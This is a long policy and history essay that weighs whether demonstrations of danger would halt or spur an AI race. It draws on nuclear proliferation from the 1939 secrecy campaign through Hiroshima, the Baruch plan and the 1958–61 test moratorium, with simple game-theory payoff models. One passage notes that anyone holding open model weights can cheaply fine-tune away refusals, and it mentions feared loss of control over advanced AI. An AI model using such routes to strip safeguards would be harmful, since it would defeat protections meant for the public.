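# Nuclear proliferation as an analogy for restricting dangerous AI, and why demonstrations of danger may not stop its spread

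## The argument that showing a danger can spread it

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The number of countries with the bomb has grown from one in 1945 to nine today. Both people who want governments to stop or restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and people who think such a stop would not hold draw on this history. Much of their disagreement is about what happens after a demonstration, meaning any event that shows others what a technology can do, such as a test, a use in war, an accident, or a published evaluation.

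Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples of American officials invoking the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Advocates of control use the same history. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons as a global risk that the world has already governed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, though critics object that AI, unlike the bomb, is a general-purpose technology.

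### The hope

A warning shot is a demonstration that makes a larger future danger vivid without being a global catastrophe itself. The hope is that seeing one will convince leaders who ignore forecasts that the danger threatens all of them, and that they will then agree to stop.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that the United States currently has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its confidential models. They argue that a crisis could break this deadlock by shortening the time for decisions and weakening those who would otherwise block them. Their precedents include the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new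 rules for banks. They caution that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the results are best where institutions and expertise already exist.

These precedents are limited because a burnt-out reactor and a failing bank are dangers that offered governments nothing to gain. The bombing of Hiroshima showed governments both the danger of nuclear weapons and the advantage of having them.

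*AI Hiroshima*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the vivid destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 made leaders less willing to use nuclear weapons later, and so helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war. Its author admits to relying on prior belief rather than research. Even if the suggestion is right, it concerns whether states that had the bomb would use it, and leaves open whether Hiroshima slowed or hastened the bomb's spread.

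Some of the strongest supporters of restrictions do not want to wait for a shock. In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

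### The counter-argument

After August 1945 no government could doubt what an atomic bomb did to a city. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949 and Britain by 1952, and six more countries followed. *Narratives as Catalysts of Catastrophic Trajectories*, another LessWrong essay, treats this spread as the predictable result of the bombings. In the Franck Report, written weeks before Hiroshima, some Manhattan Project scientists had predicted an arms race.

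A demonstration proves that the weapon can be built. A government considering an expensive weapons programme has to allow for the chance that it will fail. Another government's success removes most of that doubt, even if no blueprint leaks.

A demonstration of a weapon's danger also shows what the weapon is worth to its owner. The destruction that persuades one official to seek a ban persuades another that the country must have the weapon.

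Showing a danger can also spread it by making governments afraid of their rivals. Each government knows that the others saw the same event, so even one with little desire for the technology must consider whether its neighbour is building it, and whether the neighbour is wondering the same thing. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both understand that AI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

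An AI disaster could also intensify the race by becoming an argument for better AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical terrorist who makes a biological weapon with an AI system's help. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs a stronger AI to defend it against pandemics. The article also notes that Covid-19 did not lead governments to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more lethal or more infectious), even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. The historian Timothy Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. But in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), he fears that even a disaster on that scale would not unite humankind, because companies are competing for profit and the United States and China are competing for power. Apart from the Covid-19 case, which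 is limited evidence, these claims are forecasts.

### What pushes the other way

A demonstration can set off effects that favour restraint, meaning a decision or agreement not to build, test, release or pass on a technology.

Most obviously, public backlash makes a programme politically harder to pursue, at least for governments that face voters. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the poll measured opinion in calm conditions, and a shock can shift opinion in unexpected directions. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do that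 and the attacks gave them an opportunity. On this reading, a frightening event helps whoever has a plan ready, which could include advocates of a ban.

Awareness of shared risk may matter more. If a technology endangers the state that builds it as well as everyone else, understanding the danger better gives each state a selfish reason to hold back. How far this applies to nuclear weapons is debatable, since a warhead in a guarded store does its owner little harm. By contrast, the loss of control that people fear from advanced AI would harm the developer too.

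Finally, the states and firms that already have the technology may agree to withhold its ingredients from everyone else. That can work only if they are able to withhold them, and bombs and AI models differ greatly in this respect.

### What a bomb needs, and what an AI model is

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making this material is the hard part of making a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb requires. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions but is about 1% heavier, so a state has to separate the two by mass, usually with long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Weapons designers generally want uranium that is around 90% uranium-235. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make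 it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then extract it chemically from the intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce these two materials and only a small part on designing the weapons.

Fissile material is therefore a bottleneck. It is scarce, visible and hard to replace, so whoever controls it controls the technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) calls this "excludability" and finds no equivalent in AI, though computing power comes closest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders in large numbers.

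A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. A large model has billions of them. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service, where it can refuse requests and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model, often loosely called open-source, publishes the weights for anyone to download.

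Anyone with a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, alters a model's behaviour for a small fraction of the original training cost. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but others who have the weights can use it to remove those refusals. The Bulletin describes this as easy and inexpensive, and concludes that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread.

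Capabilities also spread from closed models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, so paying customers can attempt it.

The difference matters for the counter-argument because a state that saw the bombing of Hiroshima and wanted a bomb still had to build the plants, while a developer that publishes its weights demonstrates a capability and gives it away at the same time. One such developer can undo the restraint of all the others at that level of ability.

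### A race in numbers

Since one event can produce all of these effects together, what matters is which of them win, and when. An invented example, purely illustrative, makes the trade-off easier to see. Two states each choose whether to race for a technology or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10, and the state it leaves behind loses 8. Racing costs 1. Each racer also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states an amount L. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One state's expected result is then:

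| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −8 − 0.1L |
| **Race** | 9 − 0.1L | −1 − 0.2L |

Racing is better than holding if the rival holds and L is below 90, or if the rival races and L is below 70. So if L is below 70, each state races whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 90, holding is better whatever the other does. If L is between 70 and 90, each state prefers to do the opposite of its rival, and the stable result is one racer and one holder.

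When L is 100, both states hold, and each ends at 0. If a demonstration then raises the prize to 15 and the loss from being left behind to 14, while L stays the same, racing against a holder yields 15 − 1 − 10 = 4, which beats the 0 from holding. Racing against a racer yields −21, which beats the −24 from holding. Both states therefore race, and each ends at −21 instead of 0, although neither has come to think the catastrophe any less terrible.

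A demonstration might also raise L. With the new stakes, holding is the better choice in all cases only when L exceeds 140, so fear has to grow by more than 40% just to keep both states holding. The threshold rises this much because a state weighs a guaranteed prize against a 10% chance of disaster, so each extra point of prize takes ten extra points of L to offset. Backlash and withheld materials can instead raise the cost of racing. If they raise it from 1 to 6, both states hold again at L = 100, even with the higher prize.

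### What the published models add

Researchers have built more careful versions of this game for AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If the advantage of coming first exceeds the perceived risk, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still fail to reach it.

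*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, compares AI with a nuclear arms race and calculates how likely doom must be for a mutual pause to be stable. In its nuclear model, building lowers a side's payoff by 1 and a sole builder takes 2 from its rival, so each side builds whatever the other does and both finish at −1. The AI model adds a chance that whoever builds the system loses control of it and dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom makes a mutual pause stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. Each side must still be sure the other will pause, because a state that expects its rival to build will want to build as well.

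That favours the hope, since a warning shot presumably raises leaders' estimates of doom. But a demonstration also settles doubts about what is possible, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that certainty of this kind encourages racing. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from losing control, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-take-all prize, at the higher of the two levels of uncertainty they illustrate, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once C passes about 0.8, and make pausing the best choice even against a racing rival once C passes about 2.2. Halving the uncertainty raises these thresholds to roughly 1.6 and 8.9. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the uncertainty variable describes how reliably a lead turns into victory,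 which is only a rough stand-in for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The direction, however, fits the first step of the counter-argument. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, are themselves fairly hopeful, and read the expert statements, polls and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm is rising.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares the payoffs from leading and following in a winner-takes-all race. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of investing, π the chance that the system stays under control, and D the damage to each side if it does not. The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. Both expect the same loss from a catastrophe, so leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. A warning shot that only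 raises D therefore does not change the incentive to lead. But if each side believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by D multiplied by the believed difference in π, so raising D speeds up the race. Tan makes an exception for a shock severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, by imposing heavy liability on unsafe deployment or by sharing the winner's gains.

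The cancellation depends on comparing first place with second place. Somebody deploys the system in both cases, so the follower gains no safety by waiting. In the worked example, a state that holds back lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so L matters there. Tan recognises that the model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. If both are right, the same warning shot could stop states that still believe their rivals might hold back but fail to stop states that no longer believe it. Equations cannot show what leaders actually believe after a demonstration, so the only evidence is the historical record, beginning with 1945.

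## Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago completed a secret report on how the United States should reveal its new weapon. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed exploding it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to renounce the bomb if other nations joined in supervising a ban.

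The proposal rested on the scientists' forecast that secrecy would protect the country for only a few years, because physicists elsewhere, including in the Soviet Union, already understood the basic facts of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that powers the bomb. They also thought the Western powers could not rely on controlling the supply of uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Without an effective agreement, they wrote, the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

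The same forecast also led the scientists to recommend, less famously, that American leaders put off any demonstration, even a harmless one, if they thought an agreement unlikely. Rivals would then join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the bomb worked, and the United States could use the time to extend its lead. The scientists therefore expected a demonstration to help only if a treaty followed at once. The one exception was if the public would not support further work without seeing a bomb. Waiting might then be worse, because leaks could start other countries' programmes while America's fell behind.

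A panel of four physicists gave the government the opposite advice on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They were addressing how to make Japan surrender, whereas the Chicago scientists had been more concerned with what would happen afterwards. The panel did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them how to cooperate.

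According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the panel nor the Interim Committee of senior officials it advised seriously considered Franck's ideas on international control. On 21 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb without warning. President Truman only partly followed the panel's advice on disclosure. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say it was atomic.

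Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists, had another reason to doubt the island plan. When he forwarded the Chicago report to the Secretary of War, he warned that without a military demonstration it might be impossible to persuade the world to make the sacrifices that lasting security required. His argument was an extreme version of the hope behind warning shots, because the warning would be the destruction of a city.

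### What August 1945 told other governments

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the American project's most important secrets. Before then, other governments could not tell whether a programme would take years or decades, or roughly how much it would cost. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

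Proof that a bomb can be built can make a programme worthwhile for a government that wants the bomb no more than before. In an invented example, a programme costs 1 unit and the government gives it a 20% chance of success, so the bomb must be worth more than 5 units to justify the attempt. Once the government is sure that a programme on this scale will succeed, the bomb only has to be worth more than 1 unit.

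On 12 August, the United States published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (hosted online by Atomic Archive), the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of how it had made the weapons. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it because he expected knowledge to leak as the scientists dispersed. He wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted.

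The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium-235, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of using explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. A country with no programme could learn from the report which routes to fissile material had worked. Ord finds that the Soviet Union gained less because its spies had already passed on much of the content, though the report helped confirm their intelligence, which was not always reliable.

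The Soviets did learn one important detail because the Americans tried to hide it. The first release disclosed that "poisoning", in which by-products of fission interfere with the chain reaction in a reactor, had nearly prevented the large plutonium reactors from operating. The Americans removed the sentence from the next release, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the omission.

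On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put the country's atomic work, from prospecting for uranium to building the bomb, under a new Special Committee. Its head was Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police. The search for uranium extended to Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The programme received its own budget category, and outside organisations could not ask about its work without special permission. Beria was also to organise more spying on foreign atomic projects. A history from the Wilson Center describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited. The committee answered directly to Stalin and lasted almost eight years.

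The speed of this response is the best evidence that the bombings themselves mattered. Soviet leaders had known about the American project for years, but according to *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan* (Gateway to Russia), a popular history article, they had not grasped how much destruction the bomb would cause and were shocked by it.

### A race already under way

The Soviet programme began before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. In February 1941 Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, urged the defence commissar to organise military work on chain reactions, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. The German invasion that June made atomic research a lower priority. On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence, in *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), ordered the Academy of Sciences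 to resume the research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

Moscow had already ordered work towards a bomb, but the effort was still small. Ord puts it at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programme during the war, which is reasonable as a description of the programme's size.

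News of foreign work had prompted this revival. Soviet intelligence obtained a summary of Britain's secret atomic research in September 1941, and by early 1942 it had reports that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit these reports with changing the Kremlin's view that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

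Another clue was the absence of nuclear research from American journals. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Scientific Russia recounts that in 1942 he looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. It is uncertain how much the letter achieved, since the spies' reports had already reached Moscow. But Flerov made the inference without those reports, and Ord dates a similar realisation among Soviet scientists to 1940. The censorship itself was not secret. TIME reported that scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the leading physics journal was appearing half as often.

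#### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The silence that Flerov noticed began with a campaign by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he saw that a bomb might be possible and tried to keep Germany from learning more. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how close he came to succeeding.

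Physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction needs more than one. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their results to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed to help. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed too, though he considered publication a matter of scientific morality.

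Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement, and worried that losing credit for their discoveries would make it harder to fund work on nuclear power. A mistaken American news release also made them think that the most important facts were already public. On 22 April 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb exploded, they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their result convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting research, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

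A year later, Szilard got much of what he wanted. By the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists was screening every paper on fission, with no government participation. The Americans had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Secrecy probably slowed the Germans, although it also gave Flerov his clue.

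#### The German bomb that did not exist

The United States had raced to build the bomb before Germany, which had largely dropped out. The Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for their work. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided in June 1942 against a full bomb programme. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and labour for other weapons.

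That September, three months after the German decision, the American project received top priority and a new head, Groves. Ord calculates that it spent more than 100 times as much over the next three years as in the previous three. The increase is well documented, and no demonstration caused it. Fear of a German bomb was largely why the American and British programmes existed, so Ord finds it surprising that the two countries made little effort to spy on the Germans until late in the war. His essay suggests, speculatively, that without the mistaken belief the bomb might have come perhaps a decade later.

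#### What the spies supplied

Soviet spies also made what Hiroshima revealed less important. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for a bomb, which avoided the costly separation of uranium-235. By October 1945, according to Ord, Moscow had detailed information on the implosion design, much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) defined the first Soviet bomb as a counterpart of the American plutonium device.

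Ord reports the common estimate that this spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. But the Soviet Union still needed fissile material. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and lack of uranium held the Soviet programme back. Uranium that Soviet forces found in defeated Germany allowed the first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier. Controls on uranium delayed the Soviet bomb but did not prevent it.

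### The attempt at international control

The bombings also led governments to consider restraint on an unprecedented scale. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. The vote was unanimous and included the Soviet Union. Hatz cites the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the early post-war years as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They attribute this partly to the bomb's spectacular impact, which made leaders willing to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

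In March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report made the most ambitious proposal, that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for the report. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its expert advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They believed that inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to detect small diversions of material and guess at each government's intentions. Under the proposal, any dangerous plant run by a government would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

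The earlier warning, the Franck Report, also became public on 1 May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a declassified version (*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020).

On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new UN commission. He kept the idea of an international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working.

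Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later by reversing the order. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and forgo its own bomb while the United States still had weapons. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

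#### Tests in the middle of the talks

On 1 and 25 July 1946, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with a fleet of surplus and captured ships as targets. The navy had moved the atoll's 167 inhabitants to another island. Invited observers from the countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union, watched the tests.

The Bikini tests took place at a Pacific island in front of foreign witnesses, like the demonstration Franck and his colleagues had wanted. But they had wanted it before any use in war, with an offer to give the weapon up. The United States used the tests to measure how well its navy could survive an atomic attack, while its diplomats were asking other countries to renounce such weapons. The Soviet newspaper Pravda wrote that the tests had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament.

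The first test also made the bomb seem less frightening. The bomb missed its aim point and sank only five ships, and the American reporter William Laurence wrote that much of the public's awe had given way to relief. The second test, held underwater, contaminated much of the fleet with radioactivity, but neither test broke the deadlock.

The Soviet Union was also pursuing the bomb during the talks. The secret resolution setting out the design of its first bombs is dated 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons.

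On 30 December the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Talks continued without agreement, and in 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

#### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the plan failed because of its terms. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Even after surrendering its bombs, the United States would have been the only country that knew from experience how to build them. If the terms were the main obstacle, a more equal offer might have succeeded.

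Others doubt that any wording would have worked. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, argues that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat that called for cooperation. He cites Gromyko, who wrote some 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. On this account, the Soviet proposal was never a serious offer to stop. Gromyko knew the Soviet leadership from the inside, though he was writing with hindsight.

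According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decline in initial support to the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. These explanations overlap, because mistrust led each side to demand terms that the other was too mistrustful to accept. The resolution of June 1946 fits Gromyko's account but does not prove it, since a government that hoped for a treaty might also have kept building in case the talks failed. The terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, and the evidence that he would have accepted better ones is weak.

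### How much the demonstration added

The Soviet test on 29 August 1949 surprised American intelligence. According to Robichaud's article in Asterisk, a report that year had named mid-1953 as the most likely date and 1950 as the earliest possible. Three more countries tested a bomb over the next 15 years.

| State | First test | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | three weeks before |
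| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7 years, 2 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14 years, 6 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19 years, 2 months |

The Soviet programme began before the bombings, but they probably explain much of its sudden growth. The main alternative explanation is that the war with Japan was ending in the same weeks, which freed money, labour and factories. Yet the Special Committee was created only after Hiroshima, even though the war in Europe had ended in May, Stalin already had extensive reports from his spies, and Truman had hinted at the weapon in July. Ord also attributes the expansion to the "undeniable proof of feasibility" that the bombing provided.

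The estimate of one to two years saved covers espionage alone, and it is not known how many years the demonstration saved. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb even if the United States had never used or displayed its own, though perhaps later. With Fuchs at Los Alamos, Moscow would probably have learned that the secret American test of July 1945 had succeeded, and it would still have faced a rival with a monopoly on the weapon.

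Britain is an even weaker case for the idea that proof of feasibility causes spread. Its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and did not need Hiroshima to know that the bomb worked. Ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, after the US Congress had cut off the wartime exchange of atomic information. France and China did not commit to weapons programmes until the 1950s, when they had newer reasons, including American nuclear threats in China's case. Most governments that learned of Hiroshima never built a bomb, and many later promised not to by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

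The case is stronger evidence against the hope that demonstrating a danger will stop its spread than for the claim that demonstrations cause spread. Few events could have made a danger more vivid, and within six months governments had agreed to discuss eliminating the weapon. But the United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on it during the talks. This does not rule out a different result for the plan the Chicago scientists proposed, in which the United States would have shown the bomb before using it and immediately offered to give it up.

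The danger shown at Hiroshima differed from the one in the earlier race model, where fear favoured restraint because a catastrophe would hit the builder too. In August 1945, the only country with the bomb used it against a country without one, which suffered all the destruction. For a government that mistrusted the United States, the most obvious protection was a bomb of its own.

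## The Castle Bravo test, the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, 1954 to 1963

After the talks on international control failed, there were no limits on nuclear weapons. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together, and it can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Over the following decade, the Castle Bravo test, which went wrong, and the Cuban missile crisis frightened people enough to help bring about agreements. Both superpowers already knew that the bomb worked, so these scares are better evidence than Hiroshima of what fear achieves without new proof that a weapon is feasible.

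### An accident at Bikini

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on an islet of Bikini Atoll. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers expected only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel to add much to the yield, but both did.

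Because the bomb exploded at ground level, it vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes a cloud of fallout, or radioactive debris, 100 miles wide. The Americans evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders two days after the test, when much of the debris had already landed on them.

The US government intended to keep the details secret, but the fallout had also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping. Its 23 crew members reached port on 14 March with radiation sickness, and one died that September. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, held a press conference to calm the public, but alarmed people further by acknowledging that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

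Protests spread around the world. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium within two months of the explosion. They believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by violating a moratorium. The test series had also pleased the military by showing that the United States could field megaton weapons weighing less than 10,000 pounds.

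Fallout gave governments a reason for restraint that Hiroshima had not, because it could harm the testing country's own citizens. The Atomic Energy Commission denied any health risk. Half a century later, an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). At the time of the tests, the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov calculated that a one-megaton explosion, even of a supposedly "clean" bomb, would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

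### The moratorium and its collapse

President Eisenhower saw the political value of a pause in testing. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, and the tests continued. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

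Talks on a ban began in 1955, and the hardest problem was verification. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air by collecting its debris, but a small underground explosion produces tremors much like those of an earthquake. The Western powers therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leaders regarded inspection as spying. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

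In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop its tests and challenged the United States and Britain to do the same. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and proposed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts on land. They thought it could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. All three countries rushed to finish a last round of tests, and after 3 November 1958 none of them tested for almost three years.

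The moratorium rested only on public statements, which the governments qualified in various ways. By the spring of 1960 negotiators had outlined a treaty covering everything except small underground tests, and had left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of agreement at the summit disappeared.

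On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Khrushchev gave Nehru his reasons on 7 September, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He complained that the West had refused to disarm and wanted inspections in order to spy. He also said that France, which had never joined the moratorium, had carried on testing and world opinion had done nothing about it, and that the United States had mobilised troops in response to his plans for a German peace treaty, which threatened Western access to Berlin.

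Some of the Soviet Union's reasons for resuming tests in 1961 are weak. France had not tested since April. President Kennedy's military build-up cannot explain the decision, because he announced it on 25 July and Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists that tests would resume on 10 July, though the dispute over Berlin was already serious by then. Khrushchev's remark that his country had held fewer tests than the Western powers is more convincing. His negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, also said that the Soviet Union had resumed because the United States was ahead. Khrushchev was under pressure from his generals, and Kennedy from the Joint Chiefs, who had wanted to end the moratorium before the Soviet Union did.

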